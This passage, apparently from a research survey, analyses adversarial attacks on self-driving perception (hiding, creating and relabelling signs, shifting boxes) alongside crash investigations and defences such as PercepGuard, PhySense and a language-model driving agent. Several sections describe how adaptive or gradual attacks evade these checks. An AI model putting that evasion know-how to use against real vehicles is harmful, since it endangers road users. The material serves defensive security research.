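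One likely cause is that patterns transfer poorly to an unknown system. Another "potential major factor", according to Wang, Xie and colleagues, is the memory mentioned earlier, which three of the four cars had. It keeps a sign until the car has passed it.

Such a memory can last longer than a tracker's. If a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour reads a stop sign from 50 metres away, it remembers the sign for the 3.6 seconds it takes to get there, or 108 frames at 30 frames a second. Even a tracker set to allow 60 missing frames would drop the sign before then. Hiding the sign perfectly from 45 metres onwards would not help an attacker, because the car has already read it.

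### Hiding and creating signs when the car remembers

Wang, Xie and colleagues designed new measures of success that take this memory into account. The basic reasoning needs only two numbers. Let $p$ be the chance that an attack succeeds at one moment when the car could store a sign, and let $n$ be the number of such moments during the approach. If the moments are independent, then

$$P_{\text{hide}}=p^n,\qquad P_{\text{create}}=1-(1-p)^n$$

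because hiding has to succeed at every moment and creation at only one. For an approach with 10 moments, the results are:

| Success at each moment | Hiding succeeds | Creation succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Almost never | 65% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 35% | Almost 100% |
| 0.99 | 90% | Almost 100% |

By this calculation, an attack that creates a false sign in one frame out of ten fools the car in two approaches out of three, although that frame rate would look like a failure in most papers. A hiding attack that works in nine frames out of ten fails in about two approaches out of three.

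A memory could also easily produce the low success rate on commercial cars. By the same formula, if hiding succeeds 51.6% of the time at each moment, it would succeed over four independent moments in $0.516^4$, or 7%, of approaches. The match with 6.67% is partly a coincidence, since the 51.6% is an average over different attacks and one of the cars had no such memory. Still, the low rate could arise even if the patterns sometimes fooled the commercial cars' detectors.

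The independence assumption is the most likely to be wrong, because successive frames look alike. If the attack succeeded or failed at all 10 moments together, hiding at $p=0.9$ would succeed in 90% of approaches instead of 35%. The right value of $n$ is therefore much smaller than the number of frames, and nobody can read it directly off a video.

Distance has the opposite effect. Suppose an attack has a 0.99 chance of success at nine of the ten moments but only 0.1 at the tenth, perhaps because the sign is very far away. The average is still about 0.9, but the chance of hiding the sign throughout is $0.99^9\times 0.1$, or 9%. If the sign reader has a memory, the hiding attack's overall chance of success is therefore no higher than its chance at the worst distance.

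### Relabeling a sign that the car remembers

A relabeling attack has to keep the true label out of memory and get the false one in. No published test on a commercial car has measured this. The following calculation extends the reasoning above with illustrative numbers, not experimental data.

At each moment, the sign reader reports the true label with probability $c$, nothing with probability $b$, and the false label with probability $a=1-b-c$. Assume that these probabilities are the same at every moment, that the moments are independent, and that one reading is enough for the car to store a sign. Assume also that the attack fails if the car stores the true label, even if it also stores the false one.

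The chance that the true label never appears in $n$ moments is $(1-c)^n$. This includes the case in which the reader reports nothing every time, which has a chance of $b^n$ and amounts to hiding the sign. Subtracting it leaves

$$P_{\text{relabel}}=(1-c)^n-b^n$$

With 10 moments, some combinations give the following:

| True label ($c$) | Nothing ($b$) | False label ($a$) | Relabeling succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
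| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 24% |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 35% |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 59% |
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 90% |

Starting from the first row, an attacker gains more by making the true label ten times rarer than by making the false one five times more common. For relabeling, papers usually report $a$, the share of frames with the false label, as the success rate. Under these assumptions $c$ matters more, but readers can't determine it if a paper doesn't separate missed signs from correctly read ones.

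Even a small $c$ may be enough to make the attack fail. In the *ShapeShifter* drive, the detector reported "stop sign" in only 1 of 405 frames, but that frame alone would defeat the attack in a car that stores a sign at the first reading. A real product probably waits for several consistent readings to avoid storing momentary ones. This rule would help the attack because the car would ignore the single correct frame, but it would hinder an attack whose false label comes and goes.

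The assumption about conflicting labels has an even larger effect. Take the second row of the table, where the reader reports the true label with a chance of 0.1, nothing with 0.4 and the false label with 0.5. Depending on how the memory treats a sign that it has read in two ways, the false label prevails in anything from a third of approaches to nearly all of them:

| Rule for conflicting labels | False label prevails |
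|---|---|
| One true reading is enough to keep the true label | 35% |
| The first reading stays | 83% |
| The more frequent label wins | 95% |
| One false reading is enough to keep the false label | 99.9% |

In the second row, only the first moment that produces a reading counts, so the chance is close to $a/(a+c)$, or 0.5/0.6. The last row reuses the creation formula with $a$ in place of $p$. Which rule is safer depends on the sign. A car that stored both "stop sign" and a harmless label is safer stopping, while one that stored speed limits of both 35 and 85 should presumably keep to 35.

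If the car keeps its first reading, an attack needs to work only at long range, where the sign is a few pixels high and many attacks are at their weakest. If the latest reading replaces earlier ones, the attack has to last until the car is close. The poster below the traffic light would have failed in that case, because ATLAS recovered the true colour within the last 2 metres. A traffic light system can't simply keep its first reading, since the light may change before the car arrives. A sign reader can keep its first reading, but then a false label that appeared only briefly at long range would remain in use until the car had passed the sign.

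The tests by Wang, Xie and colleagues could hardly show which rule the three cars with a memory use when the sign reader gives two different labels for the same sign. The tests used hiding attacks, which leave the sign reader with either the true label or none, so this conflict never arose.

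## When a wrong report is worse for planning than a missed object

The main argument that a wrong report is more dangerous than a missing one is that sign memories, trackers and maps of traffic lights can all make up for an object the detector misses, but help much less when it reports the object incorrectly. For example, a red light reported as green is in a place where the map shows a light, and it can appear in every frame with high confidence. Nothing looks wrong, so the planner applies the rule for a green light. If the detector had missed the light, a careful system would have been cautious.

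The opposing argument is that a missed object is worse, because the planner's most basic task is to avoid hitting things. If a pedestrian is reported as a vehicle, that part of the road is still marked as occupied, so the car can brake or steer around it, which it can't do for a pedestrian the detector missed. Many label changes also make little difference, since a planner treats a car and a truck in much the same way.

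The two arguments concern different quantities. Let $s$ be the chance that an error gets past the other checks and changes the plan, and let $H$ be the average harm if it does. A wrong report is worse than a miss when

$$s_{\text{wrong}}\,H_{\text{wrong}} > s_{\text{miss}}\,H_{\text{miss}}$$

Wrong reports have a higher $s$ according to the first argument, but misses have a higher $H$ according to the second. If mislabeling a pedestrian causes a tenth of the harm of missing one, a wrong label has to get past the checks ten times as often as a miss to be equally dangerous. That is impossible if the checks let through more than one miss in ten.

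### Six false reports

The table compares six errors with a miss of the same object. The actions are inferences from how conventional planners work, not test results.

| False report | Camera only | With a map or second sensor | If the detector misses the object | More dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign as person | May slow for the "person" but ignores the stop line | A map that lists the sign restores the stop | Runs the sign, unless a map lists it | Miss, slightly |
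| Red light as green | Drives on | Drives on, because the map confirms that a light is there | Drives on without a map; may slow or stop with one | Wrong colour, if there is a map |
| Pedestrian as vehicle | Brakes for a person in its path, but may mispredict one about to cross | LiDAR gives the true position, but the label can still spoil the prediction | Does not brake, unless LiDAR reports an unknown object | Miss with a camera only; otherwise it depends on the design |
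| Car as truck | Drives almost normally, unless it infers distance from the class | Radar or LiDAR corrects the distance | May hit the car | Miss |
| Lead car moved aside | May accelerate into it | Brakes if the second sensor can overrule the camera | The same, but only after the track closes | Wrong position |
| Roadside car moved into the lane | Brakes hard | May continue if the second sensor shows an empty lane | Usually drives on safely | Wrong position |

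A stop sign reported as a person, a favourite example in attack papers, is one of the weaker cases for the claim that a wrong report is worse than a missed object. A car should be more careful when it detects a "person" at the roadside than when it detects nothing there.

The traffic light is the clearest case of a wrong report being worse than a missed object, which is why Pavlitska and colleagues targeted its colour. LiDAR and radar don't help determine the colour, but a second light at the same junction may.

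When an attack moves the lead car's box aside, the detector reports nothing at the car's true position, just as if it had missed the car. The moved box also pulls the car's existing track away from that position, which a simple miss does not do. Ma and colleagues point out that the attack needs to succeed in only a few frames to have this effect.

No single simple rule for using a second sensor handles both errors in the last two rows. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it will brake for the lead car despite the moved box, but also for the false car in its lane. If it brakes only when both sensors agree, it will ignore the false car but may fail to brake for the lead car.

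### Changing labels in Tempe

The best-documented example of wrong labels in a self-driving car involved no attacker. On 18 March 2018, a test SUV operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) lists how the software classified her and where it expected her to go:

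| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the left lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's path |
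| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's path |

The first label came from radar and all the later ones from LiDAR. The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its label. It normally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane had the goal of following that lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" object and treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's past positions, which were the evidence that the woman was walking across the road.

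The lost history explains only part of the error, because the wrong label also led to a wrong prediction when it was steady. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the label stayed "bicycle" and the software used the history it had since gathered, but it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. A steady "pedestrian" label might have worked better, because the software could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed. However, the NTSB also found that the design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

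That one second determined whether the automated system could stop the SUV in time. The system could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but it needed 1.4 seconds to reach that level because the rate at which braking could build up was limited. From 20 metres per second, the SUV would need about 42 metres to stop, 26 while the braking built up and 16 after that. By the NTSB's speeds and distances, it was about 47 metres away at 2.5 seconds before impact and about 27 metres away at 1.5 seconds. The software then planned to steer around an object it had classified as stationary by passing on its right, the direction in which the woman was walking.

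The crash is a strong counterexample to the argument that a car can avoid a mislabeled obstacle because the obstacle still occupies space. The sensors kept detecting the woman, but she was outside the SUV's path until the last moments. To avoid her, the software had to predict where she was going, and it relied on the label to do that.

The crash does not show that a wrong label is worse than a miss. If the sensors had missed her until 1.2 seconds before impact, the outcome would probably have been the same. Other safeguards had also failed or were absent:

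- The software suppressed braking for one second after it recognised the emergency, to avoid reacting to false alarms.
- Uber's system disabled Volvo's own automatic braking. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.
- The human operator looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

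Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company ran the crash data through a version from September 2018, which classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. That version included many other changes, so the rerun doesn't isolate the effect of keeping past positions.

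Most of the difficulty in relabeling an object comes from having to produce one chosen label and hold it. Against the old design, which discarded an object's history whenever its label changed, an attacker might only have needed to make the label flicker among any wrong classes.

### A bus that seemed to keep moving

Five years later, a driverless car made a similar error about movement without a wrong label. On 23 March 2023, a car operated by Cruise ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco, at about 10 miles per hour according to The Robot Report. Cruise described the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), which it filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA.

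The bus had pulled out in front of the car, which at first detected both sections of the bus. The rear section then blocked the car's view of the front one. When the bus slowed, the software inferred that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would move with it, so the car braked too late. The recall covered 300 vehicles, and Cruise reported no other collision from the same fault.

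The filing describes a false prediction of movement. Nothing in it suggests that the detector put the rear of the bus in the wrong place.

The collision is better evidence than Tempe that a wrong report can be worse than a missed object. If the software had dropped the hidden front section, it would presumably have relied on the rear section, which was in view and slowing down. Instead, it used its memory of the front section over a correct observation of the rear, although remembering unseen objects normally protects against misses. A false track after a box-shifting attack is dangerous in the same way, because the software keeps predicting its motion after the evidence for it has gone.

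Neither accident shows how often an attacker could cause such errors. In Tempe the labels came from radar and LiDAR, which a printed pattern made for a camera would not affect, and in San Francisco the bus really did block the view of its own front section. But the two investigations establish that a car can hit an object its software has detected and kept tracking, because the software made a wrong inference about the object's movement, so an attack that caused the same wrong inference would not need to hide the object.

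### Scoring errors by their effect on the plan

Accidents are too rare for a general comparison of wrong and missing reports. Researchers have therefore tried to score detection errors in recorded traffic by running a planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural network to predict where a car will drive next. Their score is

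$$\text{PKL}=\sum_{0<\Delta\le T} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o^*)\;\Vert\;p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o)\big)$$

Here $x_{t+\Delta}$ is the car's own position $\Delta$ seconds from now, $o^*$ stands for the true objects and $o$ for the detected ones. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero if the error leaves the plan unchanged.

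They applied the score to a leading detector of the time on the nuScenes recordings. The worst error was a false box just in front of the car, which made the truck ahead seem to be moving backwards. The planner then predicted that the car would stop instead of continuing. Most of the other worst-scoring errors also included false objects close to the car.

This result does not directly support the claim, because the score measures how much the plan changes, not how much harm follows. Suppose the planner should drive on with probability 0.9 and stop with probability 0.1, and a false obstacle reverses the two probabilities. The divergence is 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9, or 1.76. A missed obstacle that reverses a plan to stop in the same way also gives a divergence of 1.76, although the false obstacle causes a needless stop and the missed one causes a collision.

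The score also can't detect an attack that changes only the class. The network receives parts of the map and the outlines of the boxes but no class labels, so a pedestrian reported as a vehicle with an unchanged box scores zero.

Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, objected that a large change of plan can be harmless and a small one fatal. A car may make a wide detour around a cone that isn't there, or swerve slightly and hit a real one. They look instead at the utilities by which a planner compares possible actions:

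$$\Delta\xi=\big[U(q,a^*)-U(q,a)\big]-\big[U(p,a^*)-U(p,a)\big]$$

$U(p,a)$ is the expected utility of action $a$ in the true situation $p$, and $U(q,a)$ is its expected utility in the reported situation $q$. $a^*$ is the best action in the true situation. The score is the lowest $\Delta\xi$ over all alternatives $a$, so it measures how much the error weakens the case for $a^*$.

This improves on comparing paths, but it doesn't show whether a false obstacle is worse than a missed one. Suppose the penalty is 5 for stopping, 0 for driving on along a clear road, and 100 for hitting an obstacle. For a false obstacle, $\Delta\xi$ is (−100 + 5) − (0 + 5) = −100. For a missed obstacle, it is (−5 − 0) − (−5 + 100), also −100. Yet the penalty for the needless stop is 5 higher than for the right action, while the penalty for the collision is 95 higher. To compare the two errors, one has to evaluate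 the chosen action in the real situation, not the reported one.

An example from Li and Yang shows that how much a miss matters also depends on how hard the car brakes. A car that travels at 14 metres per second and brakes gently needs about 30 metres to stop. By their score, the worst place to miss a stationary obstacle is therefore 30 metres ahead. A miss at 20 metres matters less because the car would hit the obstacle even if it detected it correctly. Their tests with artificial errors covered false objects, missed objects, and errors in position, direction, speed and size, but not errors in class.

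In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) score a false object by how much speed the car would lose because of it, and a missed object by the hardest braking it would require. One false object on nuScenes lasted 19 seconds and called for only gentle braking, at most 1.6 metres per second squared, but the car would have lost 7.2 metres per second in total. Between 65% and 93% of all errors fell below their thresholds for critical errors.

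The separate units make each score easier to interpret, but they provide no way to weigh lost speed against hard braking. The method also ignores class and applies a hard distance cutoff to shifted boxes. A box 2.1 metres from the true position counts as both a missed object and a false one, while a box 1.9 metres away counts as correct. A 1.9-metre shift would be enough to put the parked car from the tracking example in the vehicle's path.

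Like missed objects, some wrong reports make the car brake too little or too late. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) identifies missed objects and overestimated distances as the errors that are typically critical for planning. By that standard, a lead car with a shrunken box is more like a missed car than a false obstacle.

It is also unclear how well planner-based scores predict driving. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) put 16 detectors into the same simulated car and counted its collisions. The number of collisions correlated less strongly with the average distance between plans made with true and detected objects (0.77) than with ordinary average precision (0.90). They used only one planner and did not test the scores of Philion and colleagues or Li and Yang, but their result suggests that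 including a planner doesn't necessarily make a score a better guide to safety.

Whether a detection error affects the plan depends heavily on the planner. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) compared plans based on a low-compute detector and a full one in 1,440 recorded situations. Switching detectors changed how far the plan departed from the recorded drive in 104 situations with one planner and in 30 with another. Most ordinary errors evidently don't affect the plan, but an attacker can choose an object and a moment for which an error would.

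### Both kinds of error on the same driving agents

In *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks*, Song, Ozmen and colleagues (2024) tested wrong and missing reports on the same four experimental agents, in which a language model reads a text description of the traffic and chooses a manoeuvre. They falsified the description directly, so the results show how the agents respond to an error but not how easily an attacker could cause one.

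Each agent faced 46 scenarios with detection errors (14 with wrong labels, 14 with missing objects and 18 with false objects) and 20 in which a box moved into or out of the lane. The table gives the percentage that ended in a crash or a traffic violation.

| Agent | Detection errors | Moved boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-Driver | 71.7 | 75 |
| DiLu | 76.1 | 75 |
| GPT-Driver | 30.4 | 80 |
| LLM-Assist | 58.7 | 60 |
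| All four | 59.2 | 72.5 |

Nearly all of the difference that makes moved boxes seem worse comes from GPT-Driver. Without it, the rates are 69% and 70%. The first column also combines wrong labels with missing and false objects, so it can't show whether a wrong label did more damage than a miss.

One scenario shows how a false label can give an agent a reason to take the wrong action. The software reported a stop sign as a speed limit of 100 kilometres per hour while the car was travelling at 43. DiLu, which receives no earlier frames, decided to accelerate because the car was below the limit. GPT-Driver, which does receive them, noted that the sign had changed but still did not brake. If the software had missed the sign instead, the agents would still have had no stop sign to obey, but they would not have been given a new limit to accelerate towards.

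### Conditions for the claim

An error affects planning only if it changes something the planner uses and the false value calls for a different action from the true one. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists an obstacle's existence, position and class among the planner's inputs, as well as the state of signs and signals. Reporting a red light as green at a junction always meets the second condition, but reporting a car as a truck seldom does.

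For a wrong report to be worse than a miss, the vehicle must also be good at recovering from misses. A car without a map may cross a junction whether its detector misses the red light or reports it as green, but a car whose map shows the light is likely to cross only if the detector reports green. The claim therefore applies most to well-equipped vehicles, since each safeguard against missing objects makes a miss less dangerous but may not make a wrong report less dangerous.

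How much a safeguard helps against a wrong report depends on what the safeguard measures. LiDAR measures the lead car's position, so it can expose a shifted box if the software gives LiDAR priority over the camera. It can't expose a false signal colour. When a pedestrian is reported as a vehicle, LiDAR can measure the pedestrian's true movement, but this helps only if the software gives that measurement more weight than the behaviour predicted from the label.

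Finally, the wrong action has to do enough harm. Wrongly reporting that a parked car is entering the lane is worse than missing the car, mainly because a vehicle can usually pass an undetected parked car safely. The false report causes a needless stop, which is dangerous if someone is following closely but usually much less dangerous than failing to detect a person in the road.

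## Checks that compare a label or box with motion and context

A mislabelled or misplaced object, unlike a missed one, still appears in the detector's output, so software can compare its label or box with its movement, size and surroundings. If a detector labels the car ahead as a person, for example, this "person" is wider than it is tall and travels at 60 kilometres per hour. Several groups have built checks that look for such contradictions. Because these checks examine the detector's output instead of changing the detector, as adversarial training does, they depend less on how the attacker caused the error.

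### Comparing a label with a track

Man, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, presented a check called PercepGuard that works from the boxes alone. It has four steps:

1. The detector and tracker supply a label $c$ for an object and its boxes $b_1,\dots,b_N$ in successive frames. Each box consists of a centre, a height and a width.
2. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory of it, reads the boxes in order. It never receives the image.
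3. After each box, the network predicts which class of object would move and change shape in this way.
4. If the prediction $c'$ differs from $c$ once a minimum number of frames has passed, the check raises an alarm.

In symbols,

$$g_i=R(b_i,\,g_{i-1}),\qquad c'=\arg\max C(g_N)$$

where $g_i$ is the memory after frame $i$, $R$ is the rule that updates it, and $C$ turns the memory into a score for each class.

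Man and colleagues trained the network on Berkeley driving videos with five classes: bikes, buses, cars, pedestrians and trucks. It raised a false alarm for 5% of objects that nobody had attacked. Five frames were enough for a decision, which is about a second of video because the videos had 5 frames a second. Man and colleagues give the time as 0.17 seconds, based on 30 frames a second.

A false-alarm rate of 5% is high for a check that runs in a car. The full collection has about 130,000 objects in 1,600 clips of 40 seconds, or about 80 objects per clip. If the rate held for all these objects, the check would raise about four false alarms every 40 seconds.

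To test detection, the researchers made YOLOv3 report cars as people. The table covers two attacks, one with their largest patch, which is 60 by 60 pixels in a 416 by 416 image, and one by an attacker who can alter more than half the image, for instance with a very powerful projector.

| Attacker | Input to the check | Cars relabeled | Relabeled cars that the check caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, ignores the check | Boxes | 92.9% | 100% |
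| Patch, allows for the check | Boxes | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Over half the image, allows for the check | Boxes | 88.1% | 42.4% |
| Patch, allows for the check | Boxes and speeds | 88.8% | 99.4% |
| Over half the image, allows for the check | Boxes and speeds | 90.7% | 96.9% |

An attacker who accounts for the check has to change the car's label and also give it a box that behaves like a person's. These goals partly conflict, so the attack relabels fewer cars. The boxes alone can't always distinguish a car from a pedestrian, because a car travelling at the same speed as the camera's vehicle hardly moves in the image, and neither does a pedestrian in front of that vehicle when it is stationary. The vehicle's own speed separates the two cases, because a pedestrian could not keep pace with it at 50 kilometres per hour.

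However, the speeds may not account for all of the improvement in the last two rows. Those rows use simulated driving with three classes, while the others use real video with five. In the simulation, false alarms stayed at about 8% with or without speeds.

Man and colleagues also filmed a pickup truck from a car behind it. The truck had patterns or pictures shown on a monitor at its rear or projected onto it. The check caught 43 of 45 attacks. The two it missed used pictures of people while both vehicles moved at 2 miles per hour, a normal walking speed.

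These rates hold only for the attacks tested. Xie and colleagues, who use an umbrella to draw a drone closer, cut PercepGuard's detection rate to 2.8% when they designed their attack to account for the check.

### Surroundings, size and texture

An object's surroundings can also contradict its label. In *Connecting the Dots*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) trained a separate autoencoder for each class of object, using input that describes how an object relates to the rest of the scene. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to restore it, and it does this badly for input unlike its training data. If the detector labels a car on a street as a sink, the input goes to the autoencoder trained on sinks, which are usually in kitchens. The autoencoder restores this input with a large error, which shows that the label doesn't fit the scene.

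On PASCAL VOC and COCO, the method mostly scored above 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.95 means the method rates a randomly chosen attacked object as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one 95% of the time.

Context is less useful for the mistakes that matter most on a road, because the plausible wrong labels also belong on roads. Man and colleagues note that a check on single frames can't distinguish a person crossing in front of a waiting car from a vehicle ahead that the detector has labeled as a person. The method also works only with detectors that have a proposal stage, which excludes YOLO. Context and motion work well together, however. When Man and colleagues fed the context features from five successive frames into a recurrent network, it caught 98% of attacked objects with 3% false alarms.

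Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PhySense*, combined more kinds of evidence. Their software estimates a three-dimensional box for each object from the camera image, then collects four clues:

- the object's size in metres
- the texture of several small regions of its surface
- its behaviour, such as turning or changing lanes
- its interactions, such as one vehicle following another

The software then looks for the set of labels that best fits all the objects and interactions in the scene. If an object's label in that set differs from the detector's, the software raises an alarm and can suggest its own label as a correction.

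In tests on two collections of recorded drives and one of simulated drives, PhySense detected more than 99% of the false labels and corrected at least 98%. It raised no false alarms on KITTI and had a false alarm rate of about 5% on the other two. Most of the remaining mistakes were mix-ups between cars and trucks. Yu and colleagues report on their project page that 8.6 hours of driving tests with a Tesla Model 3 gave similar results, which were slightly worse when other objects blocked the view.

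They also removed one clue at a time and retrained the software. The share of labels it corrected fell from 98.3% to 70.2% without size, 83.3% without behaviour, 87.0% without texture and 88.6% without interactions. Size therefore contributed more than movement did. This may be a weak point, because the size estimate comes from the same camera image that the attacker altered.

The same study reran PercepGuard on its own data, and PercepGuard still detected 95.9% of attacks, but its false-alarm rate was 23.3%, far above the original 5%. Yu and colleagues found that it often misclassified pedestrians and cyclists as vehicles, partly because attacked objects sometimes disappeared for a few frames and the resulting jump looked like high speed. The 23.3% rate may be too high, since a group testing a rival method has little reason to tune it well, but 5% is probably too low for new roads.

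### Asking a language model

A language model can look for contradictions without training on examples of each class. Song and colleagues, who tested the four language-model driving agents described earlier, built a fifth, HUDSON, that receives a written history of the scene. They instruct its model to look for objects that don't belong on the kind of road in the scene, movements that don't fit an object's speed, and labels that change suddenly. The model then chooses a manoeuvre.

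The table gives some of the results with GPT-4. A decision counts as safe if it avoids both a collision and a needless stop.

| False report | Model noticed a contradiction | Safe decision |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign as speed limit | 100% | 100% |
| Stop sign as vehicle | 100% | 100% |
| Vehicle as stop sign | 100% | 100% |
| Stop sign that does not exist | 90% | 13.3% |
| Vehicle moved into the lane | 97.2% | 100% |
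| Vehicle moved out of the lane | 48% | 45% |
| Pedestrian moved into the lane | 25.2% | 72.5% |
| Pedestrian moved out of the lane | 58.8% | 92.5% |

The perfect scores for relabeling depend on how the tests were set up. Each scene had four correct frames followed by three false ones, so the model's input showed a stop sign turning into a speed limit sign. A printed pattern is already on the sign when the car arrives, so the detector may misclassify the sign from the first frame. The history then contains no change, and the model has to rely on the location, which can reveal a false limit of 100 kilometres per hour beside a school but not a false limit of 50 on a city street.

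In the fourth row, GPT-4 flagged the sudden stop sign as suspicious in 90% of cases but usually stopped anyway, so noticing the problem was not enough to defeat the attack. Stopping is still a defensible choice for a driver who isn't sure.

Moved boxes were harder to notice than changed labels. Among the moved-box attacks, the agent's choices were least safe in the case most likely to cause a crash. When the box of the vehicle ahead was moved out of the lane, the agent chose safely in only 45% of cases. Newer models might do better on the same text, but vehicles routinely change lanes, so a list of plausible positions gives any model little evidence that a box was moved.

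### Why a moved box is harder to catch

PercepGuard checks whether an object's label matches the way its box moves. An attack that shifts the box leaves the label correct, so the check raises an alarm only if the shift makes the track look like that of another class of object. If the box of a parked car drifts into the road, for example, it is still labeled "car" and moves like a car pulling out, so the check raises no alarm.

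Small shifts in the boxes rarely change the class that the network predicts. Man and colleagues took 181 sequences of ten boxes and searched for the smallest change that would make their network predict a chosen different class. In over 87% of the sequences, they had to change the boxes until their IoU with the originals was 0.5 or less. The check is therefore difficult to evade after relabeling, but it also tolerates large errors in position. A tracker with a matching threshold of 0.5 rejects larger shifts, so the shifts useful to an attacker are mostly ones that don't change the network's prediction.

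The cardboard attack by Lou and colleagues, which shifts a parked car's box by disturbing LiDAR measurements, supports this. PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 scenes (1%), which is below its 5% false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, so it gave essentially no warning. The two rates come from different data, however.

A defender could instead test whether the movement is physically possible. No car moves sideways at 18 metres per second, as the false box did in the earlier tracking example. But boxes also jump between frames when there is no attack. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, one pixel at a distance of 30 metres corresponds to 3 centimetres, so a normal shift of three pixels between frames looks like movement at 2.7 metres per second. A limit strict enough to catch small attacks would constantly raise false alarms, and a check that averages over many frames would react late.

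The check in *Weighted Average Precision* (Li and Velipasalar, 2020) has a similar problem with timing. It runs the detector on the original image and on a copy with fewer brightness levels, because an adversarial pattern often stops working after such a change. Its measure of disagreement between the two results includes differences in box position, so it could register a moved box. To reduce false alarms, it counts an attack only if the disagreement lasts longer than the tracker keeps a lost object. This makes sense for hiding attacks, but a box-shifting attack can finish in two or three frames, well before a limit of 60 frames.

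Gradual shifts avoid the physical test. Man and colleagues expected that a fixed patch would have difficulty keeping a false movement consistent from frame to frame, but three years later a camouflage pattern by Ju and colleagues did so in digital tests. The thesis *Securing Autonomous Vehicles with Robust Physical Invariants* describes the same weakness in SAVIOR, a check that compares sensor readings with a physical model of the vehicle. SAVIOR did not detect a slow attack on the sensors, and the proposed remedy was a second measurement from a LiDAR.

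*VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) defends specifically against attacks on trackers. It estimates the parts of an object and compares them with the detection, so the software has evidence of the object's location that does not come from the box. They report that an attacker who accounts for this check needs changes 30 times stronger than earlier attacks on trackers did.

### Boats that don't move like their label

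In all the camera-based checks above, the attacked camera supplies both the label and most of the evidence against it. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, studied a system that gets the label and the evidence from different sensors. A camera on shore classifies approaching boats, and radar measures how they move. The threat is an uncrewed attack boat that looks like a fishing boat or a pleasure craft.

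Reifschneider first tried to relabel such boats with adversarial patches added to digital images. In 420 attempts, no patch made a detector report a hostile boat as a harmless one, though patches hid boats in up to 29% of attempts. The study used only 33 to 37 images for each detector and one patch method, so it doesn't show that relabeling a boat is impossible. The result fits the pattern on roads, where hiding was also easier than producing a chosen label.

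Hiding is a smaller problem for this defender than disguise, because a boat that the camera misses still appears on radar, and the mismatch raises an alarm. A physically disguised boat gets a harmless label without any attack on the detector, and radar and camera both show a boat. Similarly, when a car's camera system reports a red light as green, the map can confirm only that a traffic light is there.

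The motion checks use a week of position reports from vessels off the United States coast in June 2023. Reifschneider estimated normal movement from 95,849 voyages by 13,174 vessels and set limits for each class on speed and closing rate, which is how fast the boat approaches the protected site. For classes with too little data, he used a shared limit. No recordings of real attacks are public, so the tests replace the last part of a real harmless approach with a simulated attack. The table shows how often the checks flagged boats labeled "recreational" that headed straight for the site from within 4 nautical miles.

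| Check | 15 knots | 20 knots | 30 knots | False alarms, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, limits by class | 11.5% | 11.5% | 96.2% | 2.8% |
| Closing rate, limits by class | 94.2% | 95.1% | 99.0% | 4.3% |
| Closing rate, one limit for all | 91.3% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 5.1% |

The last two rows show how much the label contributes. Without it, the check still catches more than 90% of these attacks by measuring the approach, and comparing the approach with the class adds only 3 to 5 percentage points. Sailing boats may be an exception. The class-specific limit flagged all 9 simulated attacks under that label and the shared limit flagged none, but those 9 came from only five voyages.

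Motion fails to separate classes whose normal behaviour overlaps. Many pleasure boats are fast and pass close to a port, so the two checks together raised false alarms for 12.3% of recreational boats, compared with 4.9% of all boats. The checks can also miss an attacker who stays within the normal range by approaching slowly and indirectly. This attacker must spend more time in view, at least half an hour from 6 nautical miles, but the checks may give little warning at the end of the approach.

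### What a second sensor adds and leaves open

An attacker can paint a boat but has to move it for real, and radar measures the real movement. The defender gains most when the second sensor measures something that the first attack can't change. Man and colleagues tested this by letting a simulated attacker falsify more of PercepGuard's inputs:

| Inputs that the attacker controls | Relabeled cars that the check caught |
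|---|---|
| Camera | 99.4% |
| Camera and LiDAR | 97.9% |
| Camera and the vehicle's own speed sensor | 85.3% |
| All three | 72.7% |
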